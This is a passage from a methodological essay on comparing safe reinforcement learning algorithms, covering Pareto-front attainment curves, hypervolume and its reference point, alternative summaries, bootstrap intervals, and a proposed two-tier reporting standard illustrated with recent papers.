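At least three quarters of the experiments reached a return of 13 within a cost of 25, and at least a quarter reached 15. An experiment with no feasible policy counts as missing the target, whereas an average would require making up a return for it. But the three curves would look the same if experiment 4 had failed at every cost limit, so the plot should also show the worst curve, which marks the returns that every experiment reached.

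Unlike a front of averages, these curves show what a user is likely to get by training once at each setting and choosing the best policy for a given limit. The chosen policy may look best partly because of lucky measurements, so each policy needs plenty of test episodes, and every method needs the same number of settings.

Grouping the runs into experiments is partly arbitrary, since seed 3 at one limit has no special connection to seed 3 at another. If the runs are independent, the team can average over all possible groupings instead. Suppose only two settings reach a target, one in 20% of its runs and the other in 50%. An experiment with one run from each setting then has a 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, chance of including a run that reaches the target.

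To compare two methods, López-Ibáñez and colleagues subtract one attainment function from the other and shade the regions where the difference is large. In their example, with 25 runs of each algorithm, one was clearly better at both ends of the front and the other was slightly better in the middle. Someone with a particular cost limit needs to know this, and a single overall score would hide it.

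Fonseca and Fleming found a similar pattern with 21 runs of each of two algorithms. One algorithm's disadvantage in the middle of the front was significant at the 95% level but not at the 99% level. They warn that testing many points along a curve makes such results hard to interpret.

They also stress that the curves describe each target separately. If half the experiments do well only at low costs and the other half only at high costs, the median curve can look good at both ends even though no single experiment did well at both.

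*Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) provides a package that draws the median and quartile curves for two measures, so software is no longer an obstacle. By default, the package treats lower values as better, so users have to mark return as the measure to maximise.

### SafeOR-Gym's comparison across preferences

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) extends Pareto comparisons of safe reinforcement learning algorithms to industrial planning tasks, such as scheduling power stations and managing stock. Its main comparison tests eight algorithms in eight environments, with a cost limit of 25. Seven of the environments are deterministic, so a conventional optimisation solver can find the best possible reward with every constraint enforced. This gives a known point on the true front, which robot benchmarks usually lack.

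For each environment, Ramanujam and colleagues first identify the undominated algorithms, which they call Pareto-efficient. They then rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 and calculate

$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C$$

for 101 values of the preference weight α, from 0 (only safety matters) to 1 (only reward matters). The algorithm that wins over the largest part of this range counts as the best performer. TRPO-Lagrangian was Pareto-efficient in seven environments and the best performer in three, more than any other algorithm on both counts.

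Showing how the winner changes with α is more informative than fixing one weight, but the results depend on the rescaling. Suppose two algorithms have costs of 20 and 120. If the worst algorithm in the comparison has a cost of 2,000, they differ by only about 0.05 on the rescaled axis. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can favour high-reward methods in this way. The score is also a linear weighting, like λ, so a Pareto-efficient algorithm that lies below the line between two others can't win at any α.

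The bigger omission is uncertainty. The analysis treats averages over ten evaluation episodes as exact, and the main text doesn't state how many seeds they come from. An appendix gives standard deviations, which are generally small in the deterministic environments. But ten episodes of one policy in a deterministic environment are nearly identical, so they are weak evidence of what another training run would produce.

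Noise alone could produce as many Pareto-efficient algorithms as the paper found. If eight algorithms were equally good, with independent errors in return and cost, about 2.7 would look Pareto-efficient on average, close to the paper's average of 2.75 per environment. The number of algorithms on the front is therefore no evidence of real tradeoffs between them, though the algorithms may not be equally good.

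TRPO-Lagrangian's record is harder to attribute to luck. Under the same assumptions, the chance that any of the eight algorithms would be undominated in at least seven environments is below 3%. The true chance is probably somewhat higher because some environments are close variants of each other.

With several training runs per algorithm, the missing uncertainty estimates would be easy to add. A team could resample the runs, repeat the whole analysis, including the rescaling, on each resample, and plot how often each algorithm wins at each α. Readers could then tell an algorithm that wins in 95% of resamples from one that wins in 55%.

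## Hypervolume and other single-number summaries of a front

A benchmark with eight tasks and five methods produces forty fronts, too many to compare by eye. Teams that want one number per front usually report its hypervolume, the area of the return-cost plane that the front dominates. This area is unbounded toward high cost and low return, so someone has to choose a reference point, a cost and return that bound it.

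### Computing hypervolume for two methods

Suppose method A has three policies on its front, with costs of 10, 25 and 50 and returns of 10, 20 and 24. Method B has two, with costs of 5 and 30 and returns of 8 and 23. Write R*(c) for the best return a method offers at a cost of at most c:

| Cost limit c | R*(c) for A | R*(c) for B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | no policy | 8 |
| 10 to 25 | 10 | 8 |
| 25 to 30 | 20 | 8 |
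| 30 to 50 | 20 | 23 |
| 50 and above | 24 | 23 |

Hypervolume is the area under this step curve, up to a reference cost c_ref and above a reference return r_ref:

$$HV=\int_0^{c_{\text{ref}}}\max\big(0,\;R^*(c)-r_{\text{ref}}\big)\,dc.$$

Limits that no policy meets add nothing. With a reference cost of 50 and a reference return of zero,

$$HV_A=15\cdot 10+25\cdot 20=650,\qquad HV_B=25\cdot 8+20\cdot 23=660,$$

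so B leads. Moving the reference cost to 100 adds 50 × 24 to A and 50 × 23 to B, and A leads by 1,850 to 1,810. The policies are the same in both comparisons. In fact, the order changes three times as the reference cost rises. B leads up to about 26, A from there to about 47, B again up to 60, and A beyond that.

Hypervolume can also hide the difference a user cares about. Someone with a cost limit of 25 would get a return of 20 from A and only 8 from B. Yet B's hypervolume, measured up to a cost of 50, is larger by less than 2%. A leads by 12, but only for limits from 25 to 30, while B leads by 3 for limits from 30 to 50. Both leads amount to an area of 60, so they cancel.

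With a reference return of zero, hypervolume divided by the reference cost c_ref is the best return achievable within a cost limit, averaged over all limits from zero to c_ref. With a reference cost of 50, that average is 13.0 for A and 13.2 for B. The reference cost therefore sets the loosest limit included in the average, which weights all limits equally.

### What hypervolume does well

A front that dominates another never has a lower hypervolume, and it has a higher one whenever the improvement lies within the region bounded by the reference point. *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang, 2022) calls this property Pareto compliance. It says hypervolume is popular partly because no other indicator, apart from variants of hypervolume, is known to have this property.

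Hypervolume also rises with the quality and spread of a front. With the reference at a cost of 50, raising the return of A's middle policy from 20 to 22 adds 50 to the hypervolume. Adding a fourth policy with a cost of 35 and a return of 22 adds 30. The first improvement doesn't change the number of points on the front, and neither improvement changes the highest return.

### Choosing the reference point

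The reference point mostly affects the credit for policies at the ends of a front. A's middle policy contributes an area of 250 that no other policy covers, and moving the reference point further out doesn't change that. The policy at a cost of 50 contributes 4 × (c_ref − 50), which is 0 when the reference cost is 50 and 200 when it is 100. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) states that, in general, a distant reference point favours extreme solutions, while a close one gives more weight to the rest.

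The reference return has the same effect at the safe end. Lowering it from 0 to −10, with the reference cost at 100, adds 900 to A's hypervolume and 950 to B's, because B's curve starts at a lower cost. B then has the larger hypervolume, at 2,760 to A's 2,750.

Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues, in *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, found little agreement on where the point should go. On one standard test problem, different studies had put it exactly at the worst values on the true front, or 1%, 10%, 40% or 100% beyond them. They proposed a rule for fair comparisons. Rescale both axes so that the best value on the front is 0 and the worst is 1, then put the reference on both axes at

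$$r=1+\frac{1}{\mu-1},$$

where μ is the number of points in each front. The rule gives evenly spaced points on a straight front equal credit. With five points, r is 1.25 and each point contributes an area of 0.0625. At r = 1 the two end points would contribute nothing, and at r = 1.5 they would contribute twice as much as the others.

Researchers on fairness in machine learning face a similar choice when they trade accuracy against equal treatment of groups. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses the rule of Ishibuchi and colleagues. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) uses another common convention and goes 10% of the range beyond the worst values found by any method. Here is what these conventions do to A and B, using the best and worst values on their combined front:

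| Convention | Reference (cost, return) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst cost, zero return | (50, 0) | **650** | **660** |
| Worst value on each axis | (50, 8) | 330 | 300 |
| 10% of the range beyond the worst | (54.5, 6.4) | 473 | 447 |
| Equal-credit rule, μ = 3 | (72.5, 0) | 1,190 | 1,178 |
| Equal-credit rule, μ = 2 | (95, −8) | **2,410** | **2,415** |

B wins in the two rows in bold. The equal-credit rule assumes that all methods have the same number of points, but A has three and B has two, so the winner depends on whether the formula uses three or two.

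Conventions based on the worst measured values also make the reference depend on which methods are compared. If a team using the first convention adds unconstrained PPO to the comparison and PPO has a cost of 200, the reference cost moves from 50 to 200. A then beats B by 4,250 to 4,110, although nobody retrained either method.

The choice of reference point is sometimes openly a value judgement. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) deliberately uses one that favours fairness, on the grounds that fairness is harder to optimise than accuracy. This is legitimate if readers know about it, but another team could just as easily favour accuracy.

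For safety, a more natural reference point pairs the loosest cost limit that any intended user would accept with the return an agent earns by doing nothing. With a reference cost of 100, about 65% of A's hypervolume comes from cost limits above 50. If no user would accept a cost above 50, that part of the score is irrelevant.

Hypervolume doesn't weight all parts of a curved front equally, even with a sensible reference point. Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang searched for the nine points that maximise hypervolume on a front with diminishing returns, the shape that return-cost fronts have in theory. With r = 2, the best points clustered towards the middle and left out both ends. A method can therefore score well without offering anything to users with the strictest limits.

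### Units and averages across tasks

Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) warn in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that hypervolume is biased towards objectives with larger magnitudes. On a single task, however, multiplying every cost by 10, including the reference cost, multiplies every method's hypervolume by 10 and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

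The bias appears when a team averages hypervolume over tasks. A HalfCheetah front with returns near 3,000 and a reference cost of 400 can have a hypervolume of over a million. A Push front with returns below 5 and a reference cost of 50 can't reach 250. The average of the two therefore depends almost entirely on the HalfCheetah result.

Teoh and colleagues propose rescaling each objective by its range on the best possible front, then dividing the resulting hypervolume by that of the best possible front. A score of 1 means the method found the whole front. When that front is unknown, they suggest approximating it with the pooled results of agents trained specially for each environment.

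Rescaling can change a ranking. In their experiments with a simulated humanoid, CAPQL had a higher raw hypervolume than a version of the evolutionary method MORL/D, 51,400 against 48,600, but MORL/D had the higher rescaled ratio, 0.44 against 0.31. The spreads over five runs overlap on both measures, so neither ranking is certain.

They also say that rescaling removes the dependence on an arbitrary reference point. It does remove the need to choose one, but only by putting the reference point at the worst value on each axis. The end points of the front then add nothing to the score. In the second row of the table above, for example, B gets no credit for its policy with a cost of 5. Giving no credit to the safest policy is an odd default for a safety benchmark.

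### Extra points and noise

Adding a point that no other point dominates always raises hypervolume, as long as it lies within the bounds set by the reference point. A method with more runs on its plot therefore has an advantage. Noise increases this advantage because lucky measurements put points on the front that don't belong there.

Take the earlier example of equally good runs, with a true return of 15, a true cost of 25 and independent errors in both. With the reference at a cost of 50 and a return of zero, the true hypervolume is 15 × 25, or 375. If a team plots individual runs and keeps the undominated ones, the expected measured values are:

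| Runs plotted | Expected hypervolume |
|---|---|
| 1 | 375 |
| 5 | 491 |
| 10 | 532 |
| 20 | 568 |

If a team plots 20 runs of its own method and 5 of a baseline, its method would appear to lead by about 16% even if the two methods were identical. Even if the team averages over seeds before filtering, ten equally good settings with ten seeds each still have an expected hypervolume of 424, about 13% too high.

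When fronts differ in size, Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang recommend comparing the same number of points selected from each. They tested this on optimisation algorithms that produced up to 5,985 solutions per run, and subsets of 100 had almost the same hypervolume as the full sets. The number of points hardly matters beyond a certain density, but it still matters a great deal for safe reinforcement learning fronts, which usually have five or ten. Even if only the best subset is compared, a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky result. Giving every method the same settings and seeds is simpler, though a noisier method will still gain more from false points.

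### The saturation objection

Ray and colleagues defended the hard cost limit by arguing that safety saturates, meaning that below some point a lower cost is no longer useful. They note that multi-objective reinforcement learning, which treats safety as one more quantity to trade off, has no standard equivalent of that point. The same argument counts against hypervolume, which can rise because of safety that nobody needs. B leads A by 660 to 650, but B's policy with a cost of 5 adds 40 units of area from limits between 5 and 10, where A has no policy that meets the limit. Without those 40 units, A would win by 650 to 620. For an engineer whose limit is 25, B wins because of a policy that is safer than necessary and earns less than half the return A offers.

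The best reply is that the limit is often unknown, and some readers may need a cost below 10. The 40 units then represent B's usefulness to those readers rather than a bonus for excess safety. The formula for R*(c) supports this reading because, at any limit, it counts only the return and ignores how far the cost is below the limit. Hypervolume is consistent with saturation for each individual user, but it assumes that users' limits are spread evenly between zero and the reference cost.

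When the application fixes the limit, the return at that limit is a better summary than any area. Otherwise, a summary over a range is reasonable, but the range should match limits that people might actually set. A range of zero to 50, for example, includes very strict limits that may be impossible to meet on some tasks.

### Alternatives to hypervolume

Several other summaries are available, and they don't agree about A and B:

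| Summary | A | B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, cost per episode | 2.28 | 4.31 | B |
| Expected utility, cost per step | 11.98 | 11.49 | A |
| Best feasible return at d = 25 | 20 | 8 | A |
| Average best return, limits 10 to 50 | 16.25 | 15.5 | A |
| Sparsity (lower is denser) | 483 | 850 | A |

**Expected utility** imagines many users who each put a weight w on return and 1 − w on cost. Each user picks the policy with the best weighted score, and the summary is the average of those scores:

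$$EU=\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_i\big(wR_i-(1-w)C_i\big)\Big].$$

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) point out in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this summary needs no reference point, whereas hypervolume is sensitive to the choice of one. But this summary does need a distribution of weights, and it depends on the units of cost. With w spread evenly from 0 to 1, B leads when cost is a total per episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the team reports cost per step, every cost shrinks by a factor of 1,000, return dominates the score, and A leads. Hypervolume would give the same order in both units.

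Teoh and colleagues recommend expected utility when users' preferences are well known in advance, and they don't rescale it, because a real utility function already reflects the importance of each objective. That makes sense for a company that knows what an accident costs. For a benchmark, an even spread of weights is a convention, like a reference point. A linear score also can't represent a user with a hard limit, who would reject a policy with a cost of 60 however much reward it earned.

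**Feasible hypervolume** builds the limit in. Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, train agents with several kinds of reward and a limit on cost. They discard every result that breaks the limit and compute the hypervolume of the rest over the rewards alone:

$$FHV=HV\big(\{\mathbf R_i : C_i\le d\};\;\mathbf r_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Bui and Huynh pair feasible hypervolume with feasible utility, which is expected utility over the same surviving results. Both measures saturate at the cost limit, so reducing cost further earns no credit. On a two-reward version of Ant, C-MORL had by far the lowest average cost, about a twentieth of BECON's, but its feasible hypervolume was 0.25 million, compared with 7.71 million for BECON. Bui and Huynh reasonably describe C-MORL as conservative rather than better.

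With a single reward, feasible hypervolume is the best feasible return minus the reference return. For d = 25 and a reference return of zero, that is 20 for A and 8 for B. A team could instead keep cost as an axis, drop the infeasible points and set the reference cost to 25. This similar definition ranks B higher, with 160 to A's 150, because A's policy with a cost of exactly 25 lies on the edge and adds no area. A paper that reports "feasible hypervolume" therefore needs to print the formula.

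The hard cut-off also makes the score sensitive to small changes in measured cost. If A's middle policy had a measured cost of 25.2 instead of 25, A's best feasible return would fall from 20 to 10. When no result meets the limit, the score is zero, whether the method missed by 1% or by a factor of ten. In BECON's experiments on Hopper, two of the five methods scored exactly zero, so their feasible hypervolumes can't show which came closer to the limit.

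*A Two-Phase Adaptive Balanced Penalty Method for Controllable Pareto Front Learning* (Nguyen, Le and Tran, 2026) combines the share of feasible solutions and the hypervolume of those solutions into one score. On problems that train one network for several tasks, the method improved this score by up to 2.3 times, while the share of feasible solutions rose from 36–49% to 87–100%. Because the share alone roughly doubled, readers need both components to tell whether the feasible solutions also got better.

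**Average best return over a stated range of limits** is close to hypervolume but easier to interpret:

$$\bar R(a,b)=\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b R^*(c)\,dc.$$

Over limits from 10 to 50, A's average is 650/40, or 16.25, and B's is 620/40, or 15.5. The average is in units of return, and a reader can see which limits it covers. It is also the expected utility for users who each have a hard cost limit instead of a weight, get the policy's return if its cost is within the limit, and reject the policy otherwise. Like hypervolume, the average never ranks a dominated front higher, but it can tie fronts that differ only outside the range.

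A team still has to choose the range of limits. Over limits from 20 to 30, A averages 15 and B averages 8, a much larger gap than A's 5% lead over the full range. The team also needs a rule for limits that a method can't meet, such as counting the return there as zero if standing still is possible and earns nothing. Like hypervolume, the average doesn't show where the two fronts cross. A's 5% lead combines a lead at limits from 10 to 30 with a deficit from 30 to 50, so the team should report R*(c) at a few limits alongside the average.

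**Sparsity** measures the gaps between neighbouring points. The usual formula sorts the n points along each axis, squares the gaps, adds them up over both axes and divides by n − 1. A's gaps in cost are 15 and 25 and its gaps in return are 10 and 4, so its sparsity is (225 + 625 + 100 + 16)/2 = 483. A low value means users can choose between finely spaced tradeoffs, but the formula doesn't measure how good those tradeoffs are, so a method with two nearly identical bad policies has a sparsity close to zero.

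Sparsity and hypervolume can rank even sensible methods in opposite orders. In *BEAVER*, Liu, Umenberger and Chen (2025) test controllers that trade comfort against energy cost in simulated buildings. In one building, training on varied conditions gave a slightly higher hypervolume than training on a single building (93.8 million against 93.5 million), but more than twice the sparsity. Expected utility was the same for both. Sparsity therefore helps describe a front but is a poor way to rank methods.

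None of these summaries shows how reliably a method produces the policies on its front. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (*GraphAllocBench*, 2026) note that an agent can reach a high hypervolume by finding good solutions only some of the time. They also measure the share of an agent's solutions that are undominated. If three of the results in a sweep over eight cost limits were dominated, the share would be 5/8, which would show that the method often responds badly to the limit. Noise also affects this share, so a low value is best treated as a reason to examine the dominated points.

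### An interval for hypervolume

Hypervolume also needs a confidence interval. Researchers can compute one with the bootstrap if they resample whole experiments, each with one training run at every setting in the grid. They build a front from each experiment, compute its hypervolume using the same reference point, and resample the hypervolumes. To compare two methods, they compute the interval for the difference in hypervolume.

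Suppose five experiments have hypervolumes of 495, 415, 535, 225 and 455. The mean is 425, and the bootstrap interval is 317 to 503. With so few experiments, the t-interval of about 276 to 574 is safer to rely on.

Pooling all the runs into one front and resampling individual runs doesn't give a valid confidence interval for the hypervolume. A resample repeats some runs and omits others, so its front can never have a larger hypervolume than the pooled front. The whole interval therefore lies at or below the estimate, which is itself too high because it combines the luckiest runs from every experiment.

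The same procedure works for expected utility and for the average best return. In each case, the team has to fix several things before seeing the results:

- the reference point or the range of limits, and the score for a limit that no policy meets
- the units and any rescaling constants
- the distribution of weights, for expected utility
- the grid of settings, the number of seeds and the number of test episodes

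The reference point and rescaling constants also have to stay fixed across resamples. If the software recalculates them from the worst values in each resample, one bad run can enlarge the measured area for every method, and the interval will reflect changes in the reference point and constants as well as changes in the policies. A short pilot run of unconstrained PPO can supply a suitable cost range before the main experiments start.

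## Current reporting practice and the case for a common standard

Published results in safe reinforcement learning rest on very different amounts of evidence, and readers often have to search an appendix to find out how much. Ten papers from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of the range, but they are not a random sample, so they can't show how common any practice is.

### What ten recent papers report

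*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the one of the ten that follows the convention of DSRL, the suite for learning from recorded episodes. Its method, FOCAL, estimates which situations still allow the agent to avoid every violation, and trains for reward in those and for safety in the rest. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues trained FOCAL three times on each of 26 tasks and tested each policy for 20 episodes. At the other end of the range, Yun and colleagues tested each method for 10,000 episodes over ten runs.

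| Paper | Runs | Test episodes per run | Cost limit | Uncertainty | Checkpoint rule | Tuning disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 10 | 1,000 | Any violation counts | 95% interval for the IQM | Chosen on 10 separate episodes | Details in appendices |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 10 | 128 | 25 | 95% interval | Last | All settings, plus sweeps on three tasks |
| Spoor and colleagues | 10 | None separate from training | Two per task | Standard deviation | Average over last 5% of training | 25 values of λ, one PID setting |
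| Belouadah and colleagues | 5 | None separate from training | 25 | 95% bootstrap interval for the IQM | IQM over last 100 epochs | Own extra parameter set per family of tasks |
| Keswani and colleagues | 3 | 20 | 10 or 5, depending on the suite | Standard deviation | None in the main text | One setting for all tasks, baselines at published settings |

The meaning of the ± sign varies across these papers. It marks a 95% interval in the results for CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, but a standard deviation in the results for FOCAL. With three runs, a standard deviation of 0.33 corresponds to a 95% t-interval of about ±0.82, so a reader who mistook the standard deviation for a 95% interval would think the result was about two and a half times as precise as it is.

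Even a careful paper can be unclear about how its results were calculated. In their main text, Tomilin and colleagues describe the CRAX results as averages over 128 evaluation episodes, but in an appendix they describe them as sums from training episodes. The difference may be small, but a reader can't tell which description is right.

Reporting varies just as much in the other five papers. Ramanujam and colleagues didn't give the number of seeds in the main text, and Tetteh and Fleming used ten runs in one setting but three in another. Li, Ruan and Geng gave each task its own cost limit, while Wagner and colleagues counted any cost as a failure. Zhang and colleagues led with the largest reductions they found, such as "up to 74%" fewer violations.

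Three runs of 20 episodes are often too few to support a claim of safety. FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks, so Keswani and colleagues report that it satisfied the constraints on every task. Converting their standard deviations into 95% t-intervals classifies 12 tasks as "feasible" and 14 as "undecided". On ten of the 12 feasible tasks, the reported cost was zero to two decimal places in every run.

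One of the undecided tasks, CarGoal2, almost certainly includes an unsafe run. Its cost, as a multiple of the limit, was 0.65 ± 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so three of them can have that mean and standard deviation only if two are close to 0 and the third is about 1.9. One policy therefore had nearly twice the permitted cost, but the table shows the task as safe.

Yun and colleagues report several safety measures side by side, which makes their results much harder to misread. In their lane-keeping task, a vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre line. CPO was safe in 64.2% of episodes and SAC-Lagrangian in only 30.0%, but CPO's worst violation was 77 metres and SAC-Lagrangian's was 1 metre. Either measure alone would give a one-sided picture. They also report the share of safe episodes both over all runs and as an IQM. For CPO on the quadrotor task, those figures are 70.0% and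 83.3%, so the IQM alone would have made CPO look safer.

### How the summary rule changes CRAX's leader

Tomilin and colleagues summarise each method's results on CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty by its number of wins and the share of combinations in which its cost is below 25. A method wins a combination when it has the highest return among the methods with a cost below 25. The last column below is calculated from their full results with a cut-off of 26 instead.

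| Method | Wins | Cost below 25 | Cost at most 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 79% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 92% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 79% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 100% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 92% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% | 25% |

(CRPO alternates between steps that raise reward and steps that lower cost. PPOCost simply subtracts cost from reward.)

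Tomilin and colleagues report both wins, where P3O leads, and safety, where PPO-Lagrangian leads. They call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest baselines and note that PPO-Lagrangian is the safest but fails to reach high rewards, which is a fair reading. A paper that reported only one of these measures could have named either P3O or PPO-Lagrangian as the leader.

Counting wins ignores their size. In Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk without putting certain feet down. P3O won the hardest level with a return of 0.1, while the other methods that met the limit scored 0.0, so no safe method had learned to walk. P3O also won the easiest level of Walker Pathway, where the limit isn't binding, by 0.5%. If we leave out that Spider Lift level and the three combinations where plain PPO already meets the limit, P3O and FOCOPS tie at six wins each.

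The safety column is sensitive to the exact cut-off. Raising the cost limit from 25 to 26 lifts CRPO from 58% to 79%, because five of its results lie between those values. A method can also score well on safety while learning very little. Nine of FOCOPS's 20 safe results come from Spider Lift, Walker Pathway and Humanoid Velocity, where it barely learned anything. On the easiest level of Walker Pathway, its return was 877, compared with 9,137 for P3O.

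### A report in two tiers

Machine learning already has a general reporting standard in the checklist from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Keswani and colleagues include the checklist with their answers. Its questions cover whether error bars show a standard deviation or a standard error, how the team chose its hyperparameters, and how much compute each run needed. It also warns against symmetric error bars that reach impossible values. The FOCAL paper answers "yes" to the question about error bars, yet it reports a cost of 0.65 ± 1.10, which extends down to an impossible −0.45. The checklist doesn't mention cost limits, feasibility or the choice of checkpoint, so safe reinforcement learning needs some items of its own.

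The first tier is a minimum for every paper that reports a return and a cost:

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Definition of cost, the cost limit, and the return and cost of a method that ignores the limit | Treating a limit that isn't binding as a test of safety |
| Number of runs (at least five), with 95% intervals for mean return and mean cost | Mistaking variation between runs for a difference between methods |
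| A verdict of feasible, infeasible or undecided | Calling a method safe because a noisy average fell below the limit |
| Violation rate at a stated level, number of runs over the limit, and the worst run's cost | Hiding rare or severe failures behind an average |
| Return of an agent that does nothing, and a measure of progress on the task | Rewarding an agent for standing still |
| Checkpoint rule, fixed before training, and number of fresh test episodes | Reporting a lucky checkpoint |
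| Settings tried, tuning runs and tuning target for every method | Crediting a method for extra tuning |
| Results of every run in a public file | Losing failures that the chosen summary leaves out |

For the first item, plain PPO is the obvious reference when the agent learns by acting. When it learns from recorded data, imitating all the data can serve as the reference. In the FOCAL experiments, plain imitation exceeded the limit on all 26 tasks, which is good evidence that those limits are not trivial to meet.

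The second tier applies when a paper claims that its method is better in general, as opposed to better on one task at one limit:

| What to add | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| At least two binding limits per task, with every method trained at each | Declaring a general winner that leads only near one limit |
| At least ten runs per setting, with 95% intervals for the differences in return and cost | Ranking methods that the data can't separate |
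| Equal tuning budgets and separate tuning seeds | Winning through extra tuning or lucky seeds |
| Best return at several limits, alongside any single score | Hiding the point where two methods change places |
| Reference point or range of limits, fixed in advance | Picking the yardstick that favours one method |
| Excess cost during training | Overlooking harm done before the final policy |
| Results for every task on a list fixed in advance | Dropping the tasks where the method did badly |

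The numbers of runs are judgement calls. Five runs will often be too few to tell whether a method that steers towards the limit stays within it. An undecided result is acceptable in the first tier, as long as the paper reports it.

Several papers already report some of what a common standard would require. Spoor and colleagues compare every method at two cost limits. Belouadah and colleagues train CSPO at several limits on one task and measure recovery from violations during training, but they compare it with other methods only at a limit of 25. They also summarize cost with the interquartile mean, which can leave out the worst results.

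The public file is probably the most useful item. It needs one line per run, with the method, task, seed, cost limit, settings, checkpoint, return and cost, and ideally the return and cost of each test episode. For 800 runs with 1,000 test episodes each, the episode data would be 1.6 million numbers, or about 16 megabytes of text at ten characters per number. A reader whose cost limit is 15 could then check which policies would pass, and a sceptic could replace the IQM with a mean. Readers could also see directly that one of three runs was unsafe, instead of having to infer it from a standard deviation.

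### What the extra runs cost

Spoor and colleagues used about 57,000 CPU core-hours for their 2,480 runs, or 23 per run. All the runs would take about 33 days on a 72-core machine. CRAX is much faster because both the simulation and the training run on a graphics processor. Its full evaluation took two weeks on one H100, compared with close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. The main comparison has 1,920 runs (eight methods, 24 combinations and ten seeds), or about ten and a half minutes per run.

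These figures give a rough price for the two tiers. The table assumes five methods, eight tasks, and a tuning budget of 20 settings with three seeds each:

| Work | Runs | Safety-Gymnasium, 72 cores | CRAX, one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tier: one limit, five seeds | 200 | 2.7 days | 1.5 days |
| Second tier: two limits, ten seeds | 800 | 10.6 days | 5.8 days |
| Equal tuning for all methods | 2,400 | 32 days | 17.5 days |

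The Safety-Gymnasium runs last 35 million steps and the CRAX runs 500 million, so the two columns describe different amounts of training. Tuning takes by far the most compute in both. Under the first tier, a team has to disclose its tuning but not equalise it, which keeps the compute needed to meet the minimum standard manageable.

Testing a policy for longer adds much less computing time, though the amount depends on the method. A FOCAL run takes about three hours to train on one graphics processor. On a walking task, the finished policy needs 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps, so 1,000 test episodes of that length would take about 24 minutes. FISOR, a rival method that builds each action in many small stages, needs about 18 seconds per 1,000 steps, so the same test would take five hours.

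A team with a fixed amount of compute can also run fewer tasks with more seeds each. FOCAL's 26 tasks with three runs each come to 78 runs, or 234 GPU-hours. Seven tasks with eleven runs each would use almost the same compute. The 26-task design is better for finding out where a method fails badly, while the seven-task design is better for deciding whether it meets the limit.

### Objections to a standard

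The most common objection will probably be expense. A large laboratory can easily afford two weeks on an H100, but a student with a shared workstation can't, and a strict standard could shut out people with good ideas and little hardware. Fast simulators don't help everyone, because they can't speed up a physical robot. Tomilin and colleagues also made several of their tasks harder than the Safety-Gymnasium versions, so scores from the two aren't comparable. The objection has some merit for the second tier, but little for the first, since most of its items only require a team to write down what it did. A small team can also test fewer tasks and make a narrower claim.

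Another objection is that researchers have good reasons to make bold claims. Reviewers and readers notice "up to 74%", while a row of undecided verdicts looks like a failed project. Suppose a new method makes no difference on any of ten tasks, and the measured change in violations on each task has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The largest apparent reduction will average about 31 points by chance alone, and researchers could report it in the abstract as "up to 31%".

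A paper's claims can also overstate the results in its own table. Belouadah and colleagues write that CSPO consistently achieved the best returns on running tasks while staying close to the safety limit. CSPO did well on most of these tasks, but on HalfCheetah its return was 2,008, while four other methods met the limit with higher returns, up to 2,871.

A voluntary standard won't remove these incentives, since a team that follows it alone will look worse than its competitors. If a conference applies it to everyone, that disadvantage mostly disappears. NeurIPS already instructs reviewers, through its checklist, not to penalise honesty about limitations. The two tiers also require more evidence for the claim "better in general" than for "met the limit on these four tasks".

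People will also try to game any fixed metric. If the standard were the share of tasks within the limit, a robot that never moved would score very well. If it were hypervolume, a team could gain by plotting more points. If it allowed a tolerance of one unit of cost, teams would soon treat that as the new target. The two tiers therefore list what to disclose without setting a metric for picking the winner. This makes gaming harder but not impossible. A dishonest team could still train 30 policies, publish the best ten, and leave the other 20 out of the public file. Announcing the seeds in advance would help a little, and replication by independent teams would help more.

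The first tier is enough for teams with only one application and one limit, provided that they don't present the result as a general ranking. For example, a company whose robot must stay below a contractual accident rate gains nothing from tests at other limits.

The most fundamental objection is that we learn little from benchmark rankings, however well we report them. A ranking shows which implementation did best on some simulated tasks, but not why. On CRAX's Point Push, changing one ordinary PPO setting reversed the order of the methods. On this view, researchers should use their compute for controlled experiments that change only one part of a method. Keswani and colleagues did this when they replaced FOCAL's policy update with an older one that weights recorded actions by their estimated advantage. On both tasks they tested, the cost then swung more widely and exceeded the limit several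 times during training. This result is more informative than another ranking because it links a behaviour to a cause.

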